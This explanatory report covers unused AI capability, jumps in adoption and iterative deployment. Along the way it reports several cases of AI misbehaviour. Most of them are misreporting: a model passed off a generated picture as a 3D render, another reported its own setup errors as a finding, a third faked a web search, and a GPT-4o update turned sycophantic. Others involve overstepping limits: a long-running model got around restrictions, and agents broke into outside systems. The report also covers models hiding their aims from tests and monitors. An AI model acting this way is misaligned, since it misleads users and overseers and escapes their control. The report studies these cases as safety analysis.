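Estimates of the overhang also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it to agree with human judges on older models. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model was crude. A judge that never opens the 3D file will miss this. Relying on AI graders could therefore overstate the overhang by a factor of two or three.

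Where AI can't finish the work acceptably, what looks like an overhang is partly missing capability, and people who don't use AI for that work may be making a sensible choice. Suppose a failed attempt is worthless, and checking the AI's work takes a fraction *r* of the time needed to do the work by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is *r* for checking plus (1 − *p*) for redoing the failures, so using it saves time only when

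$$r + (1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > r$$

The average project in the index took a professional about 25 hours. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, handing it to the AI saves time only if someone can check the result in under 40 minutes. At 15.8 per cent, the limit is almost four hours. Failed attempts often contain something useful, so the real limits are higher, but the example illustrates how a modest gain in reliability can make a large amount of work worth delegating.

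Nobody has run such tests for most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark questions. Coverage is good in computing (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor builds such benchmarks, so it gains from pointing out gaps. Still, the count means that estimates of unused AI capability in medicine or teaching are largely guesses.

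### What a better set-up adds

A model's ability depends on how people set it up, but all of these estimates treat it as fixed. Elicitation means getting the best performance from an existing model through better prompts, tools and extra training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) compared different techniques using a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. If better prompting raises a model's score by ten points, and developers would otherwise need five times as much computing power in training to achieve the same increase, the gain is five. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above five, and some above twenty. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

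Those numbers describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they don't apply directly to newer ones. Developers now build many of the same techniques into their products before release, and Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Ordinary users therefore get much of the gain without any effort, and have less left to discover. But the techniques are still improving, so a model may gain further abilities after its release as people build better tools around it.

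The recent Remote Labor Index results illustrate what a serious set-up involves. The Center for AI Safety ran each model inside the coding agent that its developer sells, and let it operate a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours, with a spending limit of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client, reviewing the work and sending it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The researchers found this critic especially useful because the agents that do the work tend to overrate it.

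But the models and the set-up improved together, and the published results don't separate their effects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.2 per cent in an older set-up, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent in the new one. Both changes contributed to the increase, but measuring how much each contributed would require running Opus 4.6 in the new set-up.

Mistakes in setting up a test can also hide what a model can do. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. People who test AI can make the same mistake. Every measured capability is therefore a minimum, because someone with more skill, more money or a better idea might get more out of the same model.

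### How large is the stock, and which part of it is dangerous?

The four sets of numbers measure different things and can't meaningfully be added up, but together they narrow the range. For work that AI speeds up while a person checks it, the amount of unused capability is probably large. In computing jobs, people may still not be using AI for most of the tasks it could speed up, and most paying customers use the models much less than the heaviest users do. For work that AI can finish alone, the amount of unused capability was small in mid-2026. The best model did acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects, and people presumably already used AI for some work of that kind. But the share of projects it could do acceptably had grown about sixfold in less than a year, so new models are likely to add more to what AI can finish alone than the amount that is unused today. None of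 these estimates includes unreleased models.

Some unused capability also shouldn't count as available, because it is too expensive for the task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks can't justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2. An accountant who uses a cheap model for routine letters isn't wasting the ability of the expensive one. This capability may come into use later without anyone learning anything new, since Stewart reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

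The unused capability that matters for safety may be quite different from the unused capability that matters for productivity. A company usually needs AI to be reliable, because each bad result can lose it time or a client. An attacker can often keep trying, so a success rate too low to be useful to an architect could be enough for a criminal. If a model had a 16 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it would have a more than 80 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. Attempts on one system tend to fail for the same reason, so the real chance would be lower, but the attacker can also move on to other targets. Checking takes almost no effort, since an intruder knows at once whether the break-in worked. In the inequality above, this puts *r* close to zero, so AI is worth using even when *p* is small.

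Dangerous ability is also concentrated in a few fields. Kan and colleagues' benchmark, GDPx, covers the fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, including cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Few people work in AI research, so a model that could do most of it might barely change an estimate averaged over all occupations. Statistics about users have a similar weakness. OpenAI's comparison stops at the 95th percentile of its subscribers, so it could miss a single skilled group with a set-up good enough to do serious damage.

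Evans's objection is weaker here too, because a chatbot that doesn't fit most people's working day may still suit someone with one specific, harmful purpose. Much of the unused productivity poses little danger. For example, a clerk who starts using AI to write up minutes saves the office an hour. The two kinds of unused capability overlap where defenders, such as hospitals, are slow to use AI to find and repair flaws.

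## What could bring unused capability into use suddenly?

Capability stays unused because a tool is awkward, unreliable or too expensive, because a rule forbids it, or because an organisation would have to rearrange its work to use it. If one obstacle holds back many people and then disappears, use can jump even if the underlying model has not improved. Use could also jump if a laboratory released a model it had withheld. For safety, the number of people who try a tool matters less than the number who move to consequential use, which means relying on it for work where a mistake can harm people's finances, health or security.

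### A new interface

When ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, it made existing AI abilities available to anyone with a browser. OpenAI (2022) had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. Two of its developers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, explained in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the same basic models had been open to software developers for almost a year, and that ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard benchmarks. OpenAI had added some training on conversations and released it on a free chat page.

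OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to spread so quickly. The highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, according to a report quoted by Willison, but a million people came within five days. Monthly users passed 100 million in January 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). *Forbes*, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on specialised products, and returned to it only when those failed to catch on inside the company. People who knew the model well had underestimated demand for it, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of the next jump in use.

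The sudden growth in ChatGPT use came mostly from people trying it out. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Messages about work grew steadily, but other messages grew faster, and their share of the total rose from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. A bad answer to a casual question rarely hurts anyone, so the number of users rose much faster than the potential harm to them.

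### Reliability and coding agents

A chat page suits questions with short answers, whereas longer work needs many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten steps,

$$0.90^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

If checking a ten-step task takes half as long as doing it by hand, delegating it to a model saves time only when the model gets more than about 93 per cent of steps right. A small improvement that takes the model past that level would therefore move a sensible user from delegating no tasks of that kind to delegating all of them. Someone who sees only the finished work would see a tool that usually failed become one that usually succeeds, even though the model was already getting nine steps in ten right.

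Small errors matter more as tasks get longer. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right can finish tasks of up to 6 steps at least half the time. At 99 per cent the limit is 68 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is 692.

Reliability can improve without a better model. Suppose a program checks each step and has the model retry once if it fails. A step then goes wrong only if both attempts fail, so a 10 per cent error rate per step falls to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), and the share of ten-step tasks the same model finishes rises from 35 to 90 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because checks miss some mistakes and a model often repeats its mistakes when it retries.

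*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model generally writes some code, a compiler or a set of tests reports any errors, and the model tries again. Earlier assistants, built on the same technology, only completed lines or blocks of code. Programmers have unusually good automatic checks, whereas lawyers have no program that reports an error when a clause is wrong. This probably helps explain why agents were adopted so early in software.

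Coding agents often leave traces in code shared on GitHub, such as configuration files and notes naming the agent as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of projects had such traces in mid-October 2025. By 21 February 2026 the figure was 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count in early April and found traces in 26 to 33 per cent of almost the same set. But among 12,794 projects begun since the end of August 2025, the figure was 72 to 76 per cent.

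The study also measures how heavily projects use agents, based on the share of commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help. Its figures imply that agents helped with more than a fifth of commits in about 27 per cent of the new projects, compared with about 5 per cent of the older ones. Programmers who start new projects have no established routines to change. Existing projects are adopting agents quickly, but without a sudden jump.

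The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The new sample includes only projects that had reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which is easier with an agent, and a great many of them are tools for AI agents. But users can switch the traces off, so all of these counts may be too low. Models also improved over the same months, so the difference can't all be due to the loop.

This was a jump in serious use, at least for new software, since the agents were adding features and fixing bugs. The benefits may not have risen as sharply. Robbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers using an early-2025 tool became 19 per cent less productive but overestimated what they had gained. Few people may depend on these projects, too, since a project needed only ten GitHub stars to be included in the sample.

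### A fall in price

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1 model already offered comparable reasoning, but DeepSeek charged developers less than a twentieth of the price and let the public use R1 free in an app. Within a week the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

When the price of AI falls, it becomes worth using for every task whose value lies between the old price and the new one. Use jumps if many tasks are in that range, but changes little if price was never the obstacle. An open-weight release can also remove other obstacles. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run the model on its own computers. However, the developer can't withdraw the model later if it turns out to be dangerous.

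A download chart measures how many people try an app, so R1's first week is evidence more of curiosity than dependence. A firm adopting a cheaper model still needs someone to connect it to the firm's records and check its work. Price cuts are more likely to produce sudden, consequential use at firms that have already connected a model to their records, because they can often switch to another by changing a few settings.

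### Emergencies

Doctors could make video calls long before 2020, but Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, rarely paid for them. It generally required patients to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic to take the call. From March 2020 the government let patients take calls at home, accepted ordinary phone calls for some services, and relaxed enforcement of privacy rules for video software.

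Telehealth made up 0.1 per cent of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020 and 43.5 per cent in April, according to *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020) from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. In-person visits had fallen sharply, which inflates the second figure, but telehealth visits also rose from about 2,000 a week to 1.28 million. *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports 52.7 million telehealth visits in 2020, up from about 840,000 in 2019.

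Telehealth is the clearest of these cases of a jump in consequential use. A cautious and heavily regulated profession moved much of its work to remote appointments within weeks, because the rules changed just as patients became afraid of waiting rooms. A change in the rules alone might have had far less effect. Local readiness also mattered. Telehealth reached 73 per cent of primary care visits in Boston but 38 per cent in Phoenix, and it passed 60 per cent in Minneapolis and San Francisco, where few Medicare patients were in hospital with COVID-19.

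Doctors also had to change little, because they made the same decisions as before over a screen. An AI system that diagnosed patients would change who makes the decision, and hospitals would have to work out who checks it and who is liable. Even in an emergency, that would probably take longer than setting up video appointments.

Much of the jump in telehealth did not last. Among people who had a service that telehealth could have provided, the share who used telehealth at least once fell from 48 per cent in 2020 to 23 per cent in 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026). Telehealth's share of visits fell more steeply. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization*, which covers a broad class of consultations, reports a drop from 41 per cent in April 2020 to between 5.7 and 7 per cent in 2023 and 2024. But telehealth still made up 43.8 per cent of visits after the pandemic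 in the specialties that use it most, where a call could often replace a clinic visit.

Congress has repeatedly extended many of the emergency telehealth rules past the end of the emergency, as KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* describes. The rules lapsed during the government shutdown of October 2025, but Congress restored them retroactively in November and then extended them for another two years. Something similar could happen with AI. If a wave of cyberattacks led a government to let hospitals install AI security tools without the usual review, the exemption might still be in force years later, after people had forgotten why the review existed.

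### Recessions

A recession can also speed up automation. Reorganising an office interrupts its work, which loses the firm fewer sales in a slump than in good times. Firms are under more pressure to cut costs in a slump, and managers who have already laid people off can redesign the work around software before they hire again.

The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied US routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly-line work, from the 1980s onwards. They found that essentially all the losses occurred in downturns, and that these jobs did not come back after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009. They used employment figures, which don't show when firms bought or began using technology to do this work. Some firms may have installed it years earlier and cut jobs only when sales fell. In that case, the recession sped up job losses more than it sped up the use of the technology.

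Either way, the change matters because people lose their livelihoods. It takes months or years, much longer than the shift to telehealth, and could do the most harm if it came after a long period in which firms had learned what AI could do but had put off reorganising.

### Do technologies jump after a pause?

The best-known historical test of whether held-back potential is released suddenly concerns the compute overhang that a pause in AI development could leave. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for similar cases in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries on technologies' costs and output and from 21 case studies of technical progress. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then a rapid return to the trend driven by inputs that had kept improving.

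His short answer was "No". The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend and then stalled again. Few people invested much in fast cars, and with more money someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

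Other apparent matches had different causes. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators sped up after slow periods, which occurred because engineers had exhausted one design and needed another. After Prohibition ended in the United States, people drank less than they had before it began, although Heninger found no data on production costs, which would have been a better test. He also points out that nobody expects this kind of rebound from nuclear power. If deregulation brought costs down to where the 1960s trend would have taken them, reactors would become a million times cheaper, but supporters of deregulation hope for a factor of ten.

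Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 biologists paused experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later and have only partly loosened since. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that looks blocked, and the workers are slow to return. A pause also reduces demand for the field's inputs, so they improve more slowly.

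The usual objection to pausing AI development is that computing power, AI's main input, would keep getting cheaper. If a fixed budget bought 40 per cent more computing power each year, for example, it would buy 5.4 times as much after a five-year pause (1.4<sup>5</sup>). A laboratory could then make in one step an increase that would otherwise have taken five years. A financial crash that left computing power idle and cheap could have a similar effect.

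Heninger replies that AI is a major buyer of these chips, so a pause would slow chip progress. This argument is convincing for a ban on all AI work, but much less so for a ban on training new models, because people would still buy chips to run the existing ones. We can't settle the question from the historical record, because pauses with an outside cause and a clean end are so rare that several hundred graphs contain hardly any real tests. Heninger still calls a hardware overhang plausible, but says it should not be the default expectation.

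His result is even weaker evidence about existing capability that people don't use. He studied how good or how cheap a technology became, and a jump in use wouldn't necessarily appear in such data. Video calls, for example, hardly improved between February and April 2020, when their use jumped. Several of his explanations also concern the difficulty of restarting development after losing staff and investors, which nobody has to do to use a finished model. His point that regulations tend to persist does apply here, but persistent rules can either hold use back or support it, as the telehealth rules illustrate. Heninger's study is therefore a good reason to doubt that technologies return to a trend by themselves, but it gives little reason to doubt that use can jump.

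### Shared obstacles and local ones

Removing an obstacle that all users share has an immediate effect only on those who face no other obstacle. Suppose a rule keeps every firm in an industry from using AI, and each firm must also convert old records to the right format, train its staff, and free someone to check the output. If each firm has an even chance of having finished each task, independently of the others, about one firm in eight will be ready when the rule ends. If each firm had only one such task, about half would be ready.

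This fits the differences within the cases. Anyone with a browser and a question could use ChatGPT. Coding agents faced few local obstacles in new software projects and more in established ones. In some medical specialties the main obstacle was payment, while in others the doctor has to touch the patient. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion depends on local obstacles, which each organisation has to clear by itself and at its own pace.

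A single advance in AI could remove some of these local obstacles at many firms at once. Robbes and colleagues describe a study of 19 developers in which the main barrier to success was the agent's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and supplying that knowledge helped. Programmers now write such knowledge down in guidance files, and agents sometimes generate the files themselves. An agent that could reliably work out how any office operates by reading its documents and watching its staff would remove this obstacle for thousands of firms and speed up the slow part of diffusion for all of them. Learning from experiments on patients and repairing physical equipment would still take as long as before.

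A software supplier can also cause a sudden jump by switching on an AI feature for all its customers by default. If thousands of hospitals used the same records software, they would all start using AI for consequential work on the same day, with almost no trial period and whether or not each had trained its nurses to catch the errors. Without a supplier or an emergency to speed adoption, sudden jumps are most likely among individuals and in new software, and least likely in hospitals and power grids, where each site has its own equipment, staff and rules.

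## What does deployment teach developers that testing does not?

A sudden jump in use is less dangerous if developers have already found and repaired a model's worst faults. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that developers can't find all of these faults in a laboratory, so they miss out on experience when they delay a release. The value of that experience depends on whether the faults of current models help predict those of future models, and on how many people have to use a model before its faults appear.

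### A bet on continuous progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It takes a continuous view of progress, in which AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI used to hold a discontinuous view, in which AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly becomes able to change the world. On that view, earlier systems are useful only as practice, and developers should handle them with far more caution than their abilities seem to require.

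Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the strategy again in November 2026. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports him as saying that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality. He also described as lessons the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, which bore the consequences without having agreed to take part.

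New kinds of failure may appear abruptly even if AI becomes more useful at a steady pace. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's releases fit this description, since some of its systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

OpenAI's deployment strategy doesn't commit it to releasing every model to the public. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only the tools the model had helped develop.

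### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. Fearing misuse, the company at first withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. It then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. *How we think about safety and alignment* cites this as an example of the outsized caution that comes from expecting a sudden leap.

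Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in those discussions and rejects this account, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He called the GPT-2 release fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. He wrote that none of the caution was based on assuming AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried that this account shifts the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

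The disagreement is about the value of releasing models in small steps, as well as the company's history. Brundage sees the steps themselves as the safeguard, because a developer can stop between them, while OpenAI's account makes the same caution look like the product of a mistaken theory. Even if the fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated, the staged release wasn't necessarily a mistake. It delayed the full release by a few months, and nobody could be sure beforehand how people would use the model.

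### A model that passed its tests

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

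OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release of a sycophantic update. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the other checks and released the update.

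User feedback also contributed to the fault. Training scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main score gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main score has weight 1 − *w*, training favours flattery when

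$$6(1-w) + 8w \;>\; 8(1-w) + 5w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.4$$

If developers separately test two changes that each raise *w* from zero to 0.25, the frank answer stays ahead of the flattering one in both tests. When they combine the changes, *w* rises to 0.5 and the flattering answer moves ahead.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the model's sycophancy, because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy hearing that they should resign from their job and regret resigning a month later, but the rating reflects only the enjoyment. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

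This case is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Release exposed the model's sycophancy within days, and OpenAI could reverse the release. But a test for sycophancy might well have exposed the fault earlier, and some of the company's own testers had sensed a problem. Public use did show OpenAI how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could not have learned by testing the model. It had seen much less of this a year before. OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests, promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

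### A model that only employees used

In 2026 OpenAI went through a similar cycle before releasing a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored how the model behaved. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

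It then turned the failures into new tests. Staff had found that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they trained the model to retain them. They also added a monitor that examines the whole course of the model's work, because earlier safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can still lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

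To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught, and the model may not repeat its behaviour in a recreated situation. The situations were also those that prompted the new safeguards, so good results on them reveal less about other kinds of failure. The quiet weeks afterwards are better evidence, though their value depends on the monitor detecting what goes wrong. OpenAI also found that improvements on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, and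 iterative deployment depends on that link.

### How much access does the learning need?

The long-running model is a good argument for limited, monitored use, but it doesn't show that public release was necessary, because OpenAI found the failures, built the tests and changed the safeguards while only its own staff had access. Internal use also carries risk, since the effects of one episode spread outside the company before OpenAI could undo them. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

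Employees could find these failures because they were common enough to appear in limited use, and because they arose in the kind of work that employees do. Rare faults are harder. If a fault occurs once in every *N* conversations, the chance that *n* conversations include at least one case is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1-e^{-n/N}$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in *N* conversations, a developer needs about 3*N* conversations. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million, that is about 30 million conversations. If 5,000 employees each had 20 conversations a day, they would need 300 days to reach that number. ChatGPT has at least 800 million weekly users, so it would get there in under seven hours, even if each user had only one conversation a week.

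If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, 800 million conversations a week would produce it about 80 times. Public use reveals rare faults by letting them happen to people, which may be acceptable if the fault is a wrong recipe but not if it helps someone build a weapon. Someone also has to notice those 80 conversations among the 800 million. Gans's assumption that a society learns in proportion to how much it uses AI fits rare faults fairly well, but it fits common ones badly because a small trial will usually find them.

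Other faults depend on who is using the model. A laboratory's staff are mostly skilled adults who know what a language model is, so testing with them, even with another thousand engineers, won't show much about how it responds to a lonely teenager, a person in a mental health crisis or a determined fraudster. Inviting a few thousand users of many kinds might, if they used the model long enough for slow effects such as dependence to appear. This suggests widening access in stages and pausing at each one long enough to learn from it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already divides a model's life into research in closed environments, monitored internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each.

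### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also use conversations from an earlier release to forecast how a new model will behave before they release it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted faults of 20 kinds, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the rate of each fault in these replies to forecast its rate after release, which they could later check against real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

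The forecasts were often useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examined faults whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. In 13 cases, the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays got the direction of change right 12 times and the usual test 7 times. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

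The method would also have found the one clearly new form of misalignment in these releases, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But when the researchers forecast this fault for GPT-5.4, they expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. A perfect copy of the product would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the problem.

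A simpler forecast, that every fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did surprisingly well for GPT-5.4. The replays were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, and their advantage appeared where rates had changed a lot (8 of 11 categories). This result is disappointing for the method, but it is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's assumption of continuity. Many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, so experience with one model was a good guide to the next. But these were small steps within one family of models, and the faults were mostly ordinary.

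Replaying the work of an agent is harder, because the agent acts on files and networks that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. All the sessions came from internal use, so a laboratory can build realistic tests of agents without first releasing the agents to the public.

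Outside researchers have less evidence to work with. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still informative, given that the conversations were with much older models. In a companion post, OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the laboratories that built the models. Transluce, an outside research organisation, describes one attempt to change this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the six-week pilot, Transluce staff work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

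Replaying old conversations still can't replace new use, because they contain only what people thought to ask an older model, and people will try new things once a model can do them. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

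### Models that can hide their aims

All this learning depends on faults being visible. A misaligned model that understood its situation might behave well while people were watching or while it was too weak to succeed, and act on its own aims later. Even a long record of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what those aims were.

Suppose developers initially estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model never causes a serious incident. If a misaligned model had a 90 per cent chance of revealing its misalignment through such an incident during a year of use, a year without one would lower their estimate to about 1 per cent. If it hid its aims so well that the chance was only 5 per cent, a year without an incident would lower the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

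The objection is most serious when a failure cannot be undone. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day because it still had the old version and controlled the servers. A developer would have no comparable remedy if a model escaped its control or helped to kill a great many people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warned Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

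Some evidence supports the worry about hiding, since current models can easily distinguish ordinary tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. They also searched its written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about a test of its alignment, or about how people oversee and grade it.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
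|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Most of the clues that gave the tests away were obvious, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently during one. But if a model does behave differently, a good score on a test it can easily spot is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. Replayed conversations are much less prone to this problem, and developers can make them only because people used an earlier model for real.

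A second study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models handled long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Unexpectedly, all six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

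So these models did not show a pattern of behaving well in tests and worse in real use. Some of their failures in tests may have come from misjudging what the test was for. But if knowing a test's purpose changes the score, a model that guesses the purpose correctly can earn a score that is a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere. The study also can't rule out hidden aims, because a model waiting for a rare opportunity would have nothing to gain from misbehaving in ordinary work and would do it well.

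OpenAI answers the objection by keeping the steps small and the early settings secure, so that the first failures happen where they can do little damage. It says it is cautious about assuming that training produces aligned models by default. Its defenders can add that a developer who avoids using weaker models will still face stronger ones eventually, and will know less about them. The long-running model supports OpenAI's approach, since its failures appeared among a limited group of monitored users and OpenAI could pause access.

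The same case also exposes a weakness in the reply. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, so their good record was little help in predicting what a more persistent model would do. The new model described its behaviour openly in its reasoning and in comments to the user. Williams and colleagues caution that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, in which case monitors and replays might not reveal the problem. Iterative deployment has worked on visible faults that people could survive, but nobody has yet shown that it works on faults a capable model is trying to hide.

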